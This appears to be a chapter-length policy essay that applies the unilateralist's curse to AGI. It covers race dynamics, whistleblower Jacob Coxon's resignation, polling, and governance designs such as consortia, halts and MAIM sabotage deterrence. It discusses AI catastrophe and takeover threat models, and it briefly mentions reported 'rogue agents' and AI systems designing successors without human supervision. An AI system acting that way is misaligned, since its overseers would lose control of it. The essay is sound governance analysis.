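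People usually resolve honest disagreements by sharing evidence, but here the disagreement may be about whether to share it. An AI researcher who wonders whether to publish a training method can't ask many people for advice without spreading the method.

A mistaken warning should do less lasting harm than a mistaken technical disclosure, such as a published bomb design, because other people can answer the warning and listeners can change their minds. This may not hold if somebody acts on the warning before others correct it.

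### True information that does harm

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the paper on the curse, introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for a risk that comes from spreading true information. The information may be a detail, such as the genome of a deadly virus, or only a general idea. Sometimes the harm comes from drawing attention to something people already know. Publishing an efficient method for training AGI is hazardous because of the details it reveals. Telling governments that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the world is hazardous because the attention it draws to the idea may start a race to build AGI.

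The RAND model of a race between two countries shows how a single speaker can affect the public debate. In the earlier example, the winner's benefit was 10 and the loser's was 2. Going first raised a country's expected payoff by a quarter of that difference, or 2, but the added risk lowered it by 3, so neither country wanted to accelerate first.

Suppose a speaker convinces both governments that the winner would dominate, and they raise their estimate of the winner's benefit to 16. The gain from going first rises to 3.5, while the loss stays at 3. Each government now wants to accelerate whatever the other does, though nothing about AGI itself has changed. Convincing one government would be enough, because it would accelerate and the other would then do better to follow.

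A speaker who also persuades them that the danger is greater, raising the harm to 4, removes their reason to go first. People who warn about AGI usually say it would be both very powerful and very dangerous, so the effect depends on which of these claims their listeners believe. Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" mentions only the power.

Strictly speaking, the claim that AGI confers dominance is an information hazard only if it is true, and forecasters disagree about whether it is. A false claim can also start a race to build AGI, and countries would then be taking the risks of that race for dominance that AGI wouldn't give them.

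### The call for a Manhattan Project

The leaders of Congress appoint the twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The first recommendation the commission made to Congress in November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the recommendation, the government would give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give the AI industry its highest priority for supplies.

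The proposal was based on the belief that China was also racing to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that it was, and that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. Critics, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, objected that the commission had given no evidence of a Chinese AGI programme. Aschenbrenner had predicted an American government project of this kind five months earlier.

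Officials took up the comparison more readily than the proposal. In 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, began calling AI a second Manhattan Project that the country had to win. That November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses federal supercomputers and data to apply AI to scientific research but isn't a programme to build AGI. He compared its urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project's. Wright and Trump might have made the comparison even without the commission.

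Twelve commissioners couldn't start such a programme, because Congress would have to fund it. But they could officially declare that the United States should race, and Beijing could read the declaration too. Any Chinese official who wanted a similar programme at home now had an American document to cite. A call to race has an effect as soon as one rival government believes it, while a call for a law to slow down does nothing until a legislature agrees.

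### Which estimates reach the public

An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% makes a duller headline than one who says 99% or one who calls the idea absurd. If journalists favour people at the two ends, the public hears the extremes rather than the average. The extremes also move apart as more people speak. If errors are normally distributed, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates averages 2.3 standard deviations among five people and 3.7 among twenty, even if the twenty are just as well informed.

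A listener who takes the midpoint between two estimates will be about right if estimates are spread evenly around the truth, but estimates of catastrophe aren't. The midpoint between Yampolskiy's estimate and LeCun's is about 50%, while the median estimate for extinction in surveys of researchers is around 5%. A programme that invites one guest from each side could therefore leave its audience ten times as worried as the typical researcher, even if both guests are sincere and get equal time.

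To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare the estimates that journalists quote with a survey of the whole field. A handful of famous stories can't show how large it is, since they are famous because they spread. Public opinion doesn't look as if people had heard only two extremes. In a Politico poll of September 2026, 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26%, the largest of these groups, saw a moderate one, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). But the 17% who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity are very far from the researchers' median estimate.

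### Whether to warn the public

People who worry about AGI have long disagreed about whether to warn the public. Those who would leave the matter to experts fear the policies an alarmed public might demand. Large companies could shape the rules in their own favour, or governments could stop private developers and continue the work in secret. Some in this camp expect governments to be worse than companies at making AI do what people intend. Warnings can also draw attention to what developers could gain from AGI, and speakers who attach a date to their warning lose credibility if nothing has happened by then.

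The unilateralist's curse provides a theoretical argument for caution about speaking publicly. If worried researchers each decide alone whether to go to the press, the one who most overestimates the benefits will speak, so each should hold back unless most of the others would agree to speaking out. Some people in AI safety used similar reasoning to discourage colleagues from approaching politicians or stating their fears in public.

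One objection to staying silent is that silence is also a choice that a few people make for everyone. While experts keep quiet, the few companies able to train the models still make the decisions about AGI, and the most optimistic of them decides the outcome. Advice meant to prevent the curse among speakers therefore doesn't prevent it among developers. Waiting for everyone's approval also creates the spoiler case, in which one overcautious colleague can block a useful warning.

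Advising insiders to stay silent also changes who speaks more than it changes whether anyone speaks. Suppose twenty insiders each have an independent 5% chance of speaking out in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If the ten most careful follow the advice, the chance falls only to 40%, and anyone who does speak will be one of the ten less careful insiders.

The best argument for waiting to give a warning is that a person can still give it later but can't withdraw it once given. This is a good argument when there is time, but someone who expects AGI within two years gains little from being able to give the warning after that.

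Some people who favour speaking out would still not call for "more regulation" in general, because they can't control what regulation would result. They would ask for something specific, such as a rule that companies must tell the public what their unreleased systems can do. The public would then rely less on information from whoever happens to resign.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

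Coxon revealed no method or hidden accident. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. But he feared that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners, and thought people were using excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* adds that he found Anthropic's safety work sincere but had concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

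Coxon was therefore reporting what insiders believe, which other insiders could confirm or deny. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the situation as a trap in which everyone involved seems to believe in the risk but nobody believes they can stop alone.

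Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and he and Samuel Marks, the other colleague who spoke up, chose to reply. People who think the danger is small don't resign over it and rarely volunteer that view. The two colleagues' agreement shows that Coxon wasn't alone, but not how many of Anthropic's employees share his view. Public statements may also understate how worried people are. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

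Sceptics have long suspected that people talk about extinction to make AI products look all-powerful. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, because he left after four months and his shares would have begun to vest after six. He also did some of what the theory recommends for a lone speaker. He took his concerns to his bosses at Anthropic, considered a safety job there, and talked to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague, who told him that quitting was the right decision, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. But Kokotajlo had left OpenAI himself and become a prominent critic of the AI race, so Coxon could have predicted his answer.

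Speaking out can put a researcher's job at risk. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that when New York City's council asked about the firings, Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she hadn't been involved and didn't know whether that was the reason for them. If employers dismiss people for speaking, those who still speak will be the most alarmed or those with the least to lose.

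### What followed the warning

Within three days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, lists what they had in mind:

- Ted Lieu pressed his existing kill switch bill.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
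- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.
- Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of urgency. The House had four working days left before the midterm elections, and Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres. A senior committee Democrat told Axios anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The advocates of silence had feared this reaction. But the lawmaker still supported the select committee, partly so that others would do the work of learning about AI.

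Amodei published his essay on pacing four days after Coxon resigned. Coxon may have hurried him, but employees had petitioned for much the same thing in July. Trump called the warnings a "hoax".

New York City went further than Congress. On October 5 Coxon told its council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. The council was considering measures that would create a city-run kill switch, give whistleblowers a share of any fines, let injured people sue developers, and require outside validation of some systems before deployment in the city. Coxon thought kill switches might help in the short term but would not be enough without a slowdown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives only after the council speaker's office warned of subpoenas, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

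The speaker, Julie Menin, asked the executives how likely the worst case was. Dwyer said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". OpenAI is still building the technology. Fear of being beaten would explain that, but so would a belief that the real chance is well below 1%.

Coxon's resignation drew a great deal of attention and led to several bills, but no federal law. He could start the debate alone, but he needed majorities to pass a law. If he is mistaken about the danger, each legislature that must vote has a chance to catch the mistake.

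### What voters want and what politicians make of it

In the five weeks after the resignation, pollsters repeatedly surveyed Americans about AI with differently worded questions. CBS News surveyed 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, and its *Will AI harm humans?* summarized the result as a wish to slow AI down but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* both include figures on regulation. The latter reported a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post.

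| Poll, 2026 | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 13–15, 2,064 adults | Pause AI to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at the right pace | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, released September 30 | Four options for what AI companies should do | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
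| Quinnipiac, same poll | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| ABC and Washington Post, October 9–13, 2,545 adults | Whether the government does enough to regulate AI | About 67% not enough, 22% about right |

Support for a pause depends heavily on the options a poll offers. Politico offered a pause or nothing, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, and only 30% wanted to stop. It therefore seems that many people who support a halt would settle for less. Support for independent standards is much firmer, since 86% backed them after hearing what they might cost.

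All these polls were taken after the warnings, so they can't show what people would have thought without them. One comparison suggests the warnings changed opinion less than the audience figures imply. In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. People also worry more about familiar dangers than about extinction. In the ABC and Washington Post poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

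Most Americans also want the United States to develop AI faster than China, CBS News found. *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports a Politico poll in which 44% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue, but nearly half thought the country must not fall behind even if keeping the lead meant taking risks. A treaty would satisfy both the wish to pause and the wish to stay ahead, and so would a slowdown short enough to keep the American lead. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that majorities in several of the other countries Politico surveyed would accept falling behind for the sake of safety. Most of those countries are already behind, so they would be giving up less.

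Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Axios that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated." That is close to true of safety standards but much less true of the ban on superintelligence that Sanders proposes, since even the 30% who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop wanted them to stop only until someone could evaluate safety.

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) write in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump resists a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it. They report that slightly under half of adults rate competing with China as highly important, while about eight in ten say the same of keeping AI under human control. Even among Republicans, 54% think AI is developing too fast and 54% think the government does too little to regulate it. Asked about the ABC and Washington Post findings, a White House spokeswoman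 said Trump would keep America ahead in superintelligence while protecting consumers. According to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, Kyle Kondik, an elections analyst at the University of Virginia, thought the White House was misreading the public mood, and some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from its policy, especially on data centres.

Voters who want AI to slow down have no obvious party to support on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

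## Ways to lift the curse and the case against them

Most Americans may want AI to slow down, but each developer now decides for itself whether a particular model is too dangerous to build or release. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for such situations. A party that is acting for the common good and could act alone should make itself less likely to do so, to the point where the curse would disappear if everyone did the same. The principle also covers blocking, so a government that is alone in wanting to veto a treaty should hesitate too.

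The principle lets a party act if it has good reason to think the others agree, because lifting the curse means that the group goes ahead neither too often nor too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow the principle. The parties can share their evidence (collective deliberation), each can raise its own bar for acting (meta-rationality), or all of them can accept a group's decision (moral deference).

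The table applies their model to five parties with independent errors, for one initiative worth −1 and another worth +1. A group that never made a mistake would score +0.50 in the last column.

| How the five parties decide | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Good initiative fails | Average result if the two are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 58% | 0.01% | +0.21 |
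| One of them decides for all | 16% | 16% | +0.34 |
| Each raises its bar to 1.13 | 8% | 5% | +0.43 |
| A majority vote binds them all | 3% | 3% | +0.47 |
| They pool their evidence and act on the average | 1% | 1% | +0.49 |

### Sharing the evidence

If five parties average their estimates, the typical error shrinks from 1 to 1/√5, or about 0.45. A harmful initiative worth −1 then looks good only about 1% of the time. Adding parties also no longer raises the chance that someone goes ahead, because they all act on the same estimate.

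The closest equivalent in AI policy is the plan to place outside evaluators inside companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to carry out. METR has worked at Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI, so the same people can compare evidence from two rivals. This also matters legally because, as policy researcher Dean Ball points out, AI companies that exchange safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law and so need an intermediary. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests either the government or a private body.

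Evaluators also help when the evidence is dangerous to share, because they can report that a model helps people make weapons without explaining how. But a developer can pool evidence only with parties it knows about, which excludes secret projects.

People can also still disagree after a full briefing. Tests of a model's behavior can't measure how much good AGI would eventually do or how much worse it would be in a rival's hands, so two companies could accept every finding in the same evaluation and still reach opposite decisions.

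### Raising one's own bar

Parties that can't communicate can still correct for the curse. A developer can estimate an initiative's value by assuming that everyone else has judged it more harshly, much as experienced bidders lower their bids to allow for the winner's curse.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a party's estimate of an initiative's value should be before it acts. They assume that the true values of initiatives follow a bell curve centered on zero and as wide as that of the parties' errors. A party on its own should then act if its estimate is above zero. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 times the typical error, and with four, only if it is above the typical error itself. The same calculation gives about 1.13 times the typical error for five parties.

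With four parties and an initiative worth −1, raising each party's threshold for acting from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that someone acts from 50% to 9%. But it also increases the chance that nobody undertakes an initiative worth +1 from almost nothing to 6%.

The closest counterpart in AI is a company's safety framework, which requires more for a release than the managers' belief that it would do some good on balance. But the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind let the company relax its requirements when others are careless. In the model, a party that cares only about the common good should be more cautious as more parties become able to act. The companies' clauses allow less caution because they respond to the fear of losing to competitors, which the model leaves out.

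Raising the bar also does little unless most parties do it. If one of five developers decides never to act and the other four follow their own estimates, the chance of harm falls only from 58% to 50%. Nobody can calculate the right bar for AGI either, because nobody knows how many parties could build it or how large their errors are. A developer that is unusually optimistic should therefore treat its optimism as a warning that its estimate may be wrong.

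### Deferring to a group

Under moral deference, each party keeps its own opinion but lets the group decide what happens. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Their simplest version lets the tallest person decide. Although height has nothing to do with judgment, this would cut the chance of a harmful act from 58% to 16%, because only one person's mistake could then cause the harm.

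A vote does better because a mistake must be shared to matter. With V* at −1, each of five parties wrongly favours the initiative with probability 0.159 and correctly opposes it with probability 0.841. The initiative passes if at least three are wrong:

- Exactly three are wrong: 10 × 0.159³ × 0.841² = 2.8%. There are ten ways to choose three parties out of five.
- Exactly four are wrong: 5 × 0.159⁴ × 0.841 = 0.3%.
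- All five are wrong: 0.159⁵ = 0.01%.

The total is about 3%, compared with 58% when any one party can go ahead alone. The middle estimate determines the result, so a single extremely optimistic party can't change it.

When no vote is possible, a party can imagine one and act only if it expects most of the others to approve. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but even a rough guess restrains those who know they are unusually optimistic.

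Parties can also defer to an existing institution. A group of scientific journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice on them, after publication of two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons. The agreement had no legal force. For AI, the nearest proposals are Hassabis's industry testing body and Amodei's plan to let governments block models that fail safety tests.

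Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition among certifiers might produce better tests, and Ball includes safeguards to keep them from lowering their standards to win business. Without those safeguards, the curse would reappear among the certifiers. If five of them judged independently and developers could choose any of the five, a developer with a system worth −1 would find a willing certifier 58% of the time.

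### Who votes and who enforces

The 3% figure holds only if everyone obeys the result of the vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to hold a vote and abide by it. The fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome.

If the project is worth −1, the chance that somebody goes ahead is then about 17%, because a mistake by the fifth nation alone is enough. Letting that nation vote also makes wrong approval more likely when it favours the project. If the other four vote without it and need three votes, they wrongly approve 1.4% of the time. If its vote counts, only two of the four need to agree, and the chance of wrong approval rises to 12%. Bostrom and colleagues think there is a case for excluding such a nation, partly for fairness and partly to give it a reason to accept the result.

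Their proposal to let everyone able to act vote has another problem, which is serious for AGI. It excludes parties that could have developed the ability but chose not to because they thought the initiative was bad, which tilts the vote towards approval. In the extreme case, if only people who favoured building AGI founded companies able to build it, a vote among those companies would always approve it.

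A wider electorate would fix this and may be fairer, since a vote among three companies would affect billions of people. But a public vote on each model is impractical, and most voters couldn't judge the technical evidence. A legislature or a panel of governments is more realistic.

Enforcement is even harder. Courts and police can make a company obey within a country, but no comparable authority has power over both the United States and China. Any arrangement between them must therefore rely on checks, the threat of retaliation, or making the forbidden act physically difficult.

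### Designs that change who can build AGI

The number of parties that could build AGI is uncertain. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, though few of them could have afforded a frontier training run. Lennart Heim, who studies computing power, estimated in 2023 that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough to train a leading model. With 30 independent parties and V* at −1, at least one would almost certainly go ahead.

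Controls on advanced chips reduce this number without requiring the parties to agree. A country that restricts sales of chips, or of the machines that make them, can keep a foreign project from starting even if the project's managers are sure that AGI would be good. The controls become less effective as methods improve. Ball estimates that efficiency improves by about 400% a year, which would cut the computing needed for a given capability to roughly a fifth of the previous year's level.

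Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that a single international facility develop advanced AI and that member states ban all other training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Cloud-computing companies would refuse larger runs, members would keep a directory of advanced chips, and export controls would keep those chips from non-members. The consortium would start with models no more capable than existing ones and stop whenever it could not show that the next step was safe. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to this.

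Barnett and Scher want governments to be able to reduce the number to zero with an "Off Switch". They call using it the "Halt" and expect it to begin with a response to any immediate emergency, followed by a pause of months or years and then a much longer moratorium. They suggest that the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states could be in charge.

Who controls the switch affects which mistakes are likely. A single government could press it on a false alarm, whereas a single veto could stop the Security Council from ever pressing it. Who can end the Halt matters too, because if any country can leave when it thinks AGI has become safe, the most optimistic one will leave first.

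Pledges that depend on others' conduct don't change the number of parties able to build AGI. Like a treaty that needs every signature, they remove the risk that a developer builds AGI for fear that others will, but not the risk that one builds it because it thinks doing so is good. One variation would bind signatories once four of five developers had signed. If the fifth then went ahead with building AGI, it would do so alone instead of setting off a race among all five. But the four would have to accept in advance that the fifth might build it first, which is what they fear.

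The last design relies on threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a great power would try to sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence that could dominate it. If each side knows this, neither should start such a project. The sabotage could begin with covert interference, escalate to open cyberattacks and end with strikes on data centres.

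Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that states should agree on a ladder of responses and discuss which activities would trigger them. Their clearest proposed trigger is fully automated AI research, in which a large group of AI systems designs its successors with almost no human supervision.

The next table shows what each design would do if everyone obeyed it and all errors were independent.

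| Design | Who can build | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | Any of 30 developers | 99% | Almost never |
| Chip controls that leave five capable developers | Any of five | 58% | Almost never |
| Conditional pledges that all five trust | Any of five | 58% | Almost never |
| MAGIC under one director | The consortium | 16% | 16% |
| MAGIC under a majority of five governments | The consortium | 3% | 3% |
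| MAIM between two states | Either state, if the other tolerates it | 3% | 29% |
| A Halt that five governments must all agree to end | Nobody until all five agree | 0.01% | 58% |

In the last column, a good project counts as blocked even if it is only delayed. Anyone who thinks delay does little harm will prefer the bottom rows, but someone who expects AGI to save many lives each year will not.

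MAIM probably looks better in the table than it is, because one state can also carry out sabotage alone. Suppose a rival's project is harmless, attacking it would be worth −1, and five states could each attack. The state that most overestimated the danger would decide, and the chance of an unjustified attack would be 58%. Such an attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from building superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their plan, and that better communication and inspections should make an attack less likely. Their reply is reasonable if states would attempt sabotage anyway. But if most governments still think of superintelligence as science fiction, teaching them to treat it as a reason for an attack could create the danger the plan is supposed to manage.

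The plan also depends on projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that data centres are too large and too hot to hide underground easily and that security at most AI companies is weak. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if companies learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher add that security would have to keep out terrorists but still let rival states see in and interfere, which companies seem unlikely to aim for.

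### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend promising work on recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California broadly agreed on conditions for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues present the episode as a case in which people created a new procedure for deciding together because no existing institution was suitable.

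Several things probably helped the moratorium hold. It lasted only about eight months and had a natural end, the conference. The researchers belonged to a small profession, and many relied on the same public funding. They also gained from an experiment mainly by publishing it, so anyone who broke the moratorium to get ahead would have had to announce the breach. Few people had a financial stake in the result, since Genentech, the first company to build a business on the technique, was not founded until 1976.

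AI developers can profit from a model without publishing anything, by using it internally to speed up their research, and outsiders may not find out for months. They also have investors, customers and rival governments to consider. The biologists had a fairly narrow question to answer, which was how to keep altered microbes from escaping, but there is no agreement on what evidence would show that a superintelligence is safe.

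The precedent therefore gives some support to a pause of a few months with an agreed review date. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before deployment is about that long. A moratorium lasting decades would need much stronger institutions than a group of scientists who trusted one another.

### The case for dissenters

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the best-known objection to their principle. They can't be sure that following it in the past would have made the world better, because much progress came from people who acted while most of their contemporaries disapproved. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. Most of the officials with access to the documents presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

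The author of *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* thinks this concession is fatal to the general principle. The post adds other dissenters:

- Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands.
- Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery.
- Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis.
- Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

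Dissenters already face pressures such as lost promotions, lawsuits and prison, so a rule in favour of conformity would add to pressure that is already too strong. Where caution is necessary, the author would rather people argued about the specific harms.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the more numerous ones who did damage. They add that Ellsberg's case looks different if the imagined voters include the public, many of whom would have wanted to know. Even if acting alone has done more good than harm so far, the curse may have helped only by offsetting excessive deference to authority, and it would do harm where that deference has faded. They suspect it has faded in science, which now rewards people for being original and being first.

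The dissenters in the post also differ from AI developers in what they imposed on others. Semmelweis made a claim that other doctors could test and reject, and if he had been wrong they would have lost a little time. Tubman and Schindler defied people who did not seek the good of those they persecuted, so the curse's assumption of a shared aim fails. Petrov prevented an irreversible step by declining to pass on a warning. A developer that builds an uncontrollable AGI takes an irreversible step for everybody before anyone else can test its judgment.

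A commenter on the post made a similar point about technology, arguing that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, someone else would have invented it slightly later, whereas some future inventions could settle humanity's fate. Another replied that people in every age have said this about their own time. That is true and a good reason to ask for evidence about AGI in particular, but it doesn't show that every age has been equally safe.

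The argument for dissent applies much more strongly to people who criticise AI companies than to the companies. Developers earn money and prestige by going first, so they are usually biased towards acting, whereas employees who go public risk their jobs and valuable shares, so they are usually biased towards silence. Bostrom and colleagues say that their principle would do harm where people already hold back too much. Someone can therefore consistently want developers to conform and whistleblowers to speak.

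### The danger of concentrated power

Reducing the number of parties able to build AGI gives more power to those that remain. Ball doubts that anyone could gain absolute control over AI development and adds that it may not be desirable for any group to have it. He thinks governance should aim for "a modicum of order".

Barnett and Scher accept that a Halt carries some risk of authoritarian control. They rate the risk of locking in a bad global regime as medium under a Halt and high under an American national project. They argue that one country would find it hard to hijack a treaty with the same rules for every member, and they see no safe route to superintelligence without some coordinated control. These ratings are their own, and their institute has long favoured stopping.

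The objection is weaker if only one project can build AGI but several parties must approve its decisions. Suppose each of five governments has an independent 10% chance of falling under leaders who would abuse control of AGI. If one of them ran the only project, the chance of abuse would be 10%. If the project needed the approval of three of the five, the chance would be about 0.9%.

That protection could fail if one government seized the facility. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, but a small host country couldn't defend the building against a great power. They also mention spreading the work across a small network of laboratories, which would be harder to seize but easier to steal from. Rendall and colleagues compare such consortiums to the 1946 American plans for international control of atomic energy. Those plans failed, and some of the same obstacles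 remain.

### Verification and hidden projects

All of these designs except unilateral chip controls depend on finding out what other parties are doing. Hausenloy and colleagues think domestic checks would be easy because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' training runs, but such checks would miss developers that own their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that chips report their location and that AI systems help inspect data centres, but they say work on these methods is at an early stage.

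A treaty is easier to verify when fewer parties are able to cheat. Suppose each capable party has an independent 2% chance of running a secret project that inspectors miss. The chance of at least one such project is 45% with 30 capable parties and 10% with five. Because chip controls reduce the number of capable parties, they and a treaty work better together than either does alone, although countries cut off from chips may be less willing to sign the treaty.

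Inspections would get harder as the computing needed for a given capability fell. If it fell to a fifth each year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to drop to about 3 × 10^22 after five years to cover equally capable models, and many more computers would come under it. A halt would probably slow this trend, because researchers need computing power to find better methods. Rendall and colleagues still expect that in the long run people will be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspections could give safety researchers years, but perhaps not decades.

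### When the group shares a mistake

A vote protects against individual errors only if the voters make different ones. If three of the five voters take their view from the same source, they control the result, and the chance of approving an initiative worth −1 rises from 3% to 16%, the same as if their source had decided alone. A panel whose members all trusted one pessimist could also block something valuable for years.

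A rule that encourages conformity may make this worse by discouraging people from forming their own views. A commenter on the LessWrong post cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that when forecasters who usually differ reach the same conclusion, one should become even more confident in it. This holds only if they reached it separately. The commenter's solution, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", resembles the slogan of Bostrom and colleagues.

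For AI, this suggests that evaluators should share raw data before opinions, and that a panel should record each member's estimate before discussion. It is also a reason to fund several evaluators that use different methods.

### Helpful acts that nobody needs to approve

Some initiatives are better when any party can take them alone. One example is the American decision to tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links, and sharing a reliable way to keep advanced AI under control would be another. Rendall and colleagues add that sharing signals that a country would rather cooperate than race, which may help persuade a rival to hold back.

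Having many parties is then an advantage. If five research groups each have an independent 20% chance of solving a safety problem within some period, the chance that at least one does is 67%, compared with 20% for a single consortium that is no more capable than one group. A consortium would have more money and staff than one group, so the real gap would be smaller, but Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. A ban on large training runs that left smaller safety research free would keep some of this benefit.

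Shared safety methods are less risky than published weights partly because other people must choose to use them. A laboratory can test a method first and reject it if it fails. Published weights give the same power to everyone who downloads them, including those who want to do harm.

But some safety methods are dangerous to share. For example, a technique that achieves the same ability with a smaller, more understandable model could make the largest models far more capable if applied to them. Hausenloy and colleagues, who give this example, want the consortium to vet such work before showing it even to researchers from member countries. A flawed method could also spread false confidence, especially if every developer adopted it.

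A country can also stop its own developers first. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could halt frontier development at home and use its lead to negotiate an international halt. Stopping would be expensive, so other governments would have more reason to believe Washington was serious than if it only made a speech. Barnett and Scher don't think a national halt would be stable for long, and if the American lead were small or had disappeared, China would have to stop at the same time. A halt of a few months would carry less risk, and the United States could end it if no other country followed.
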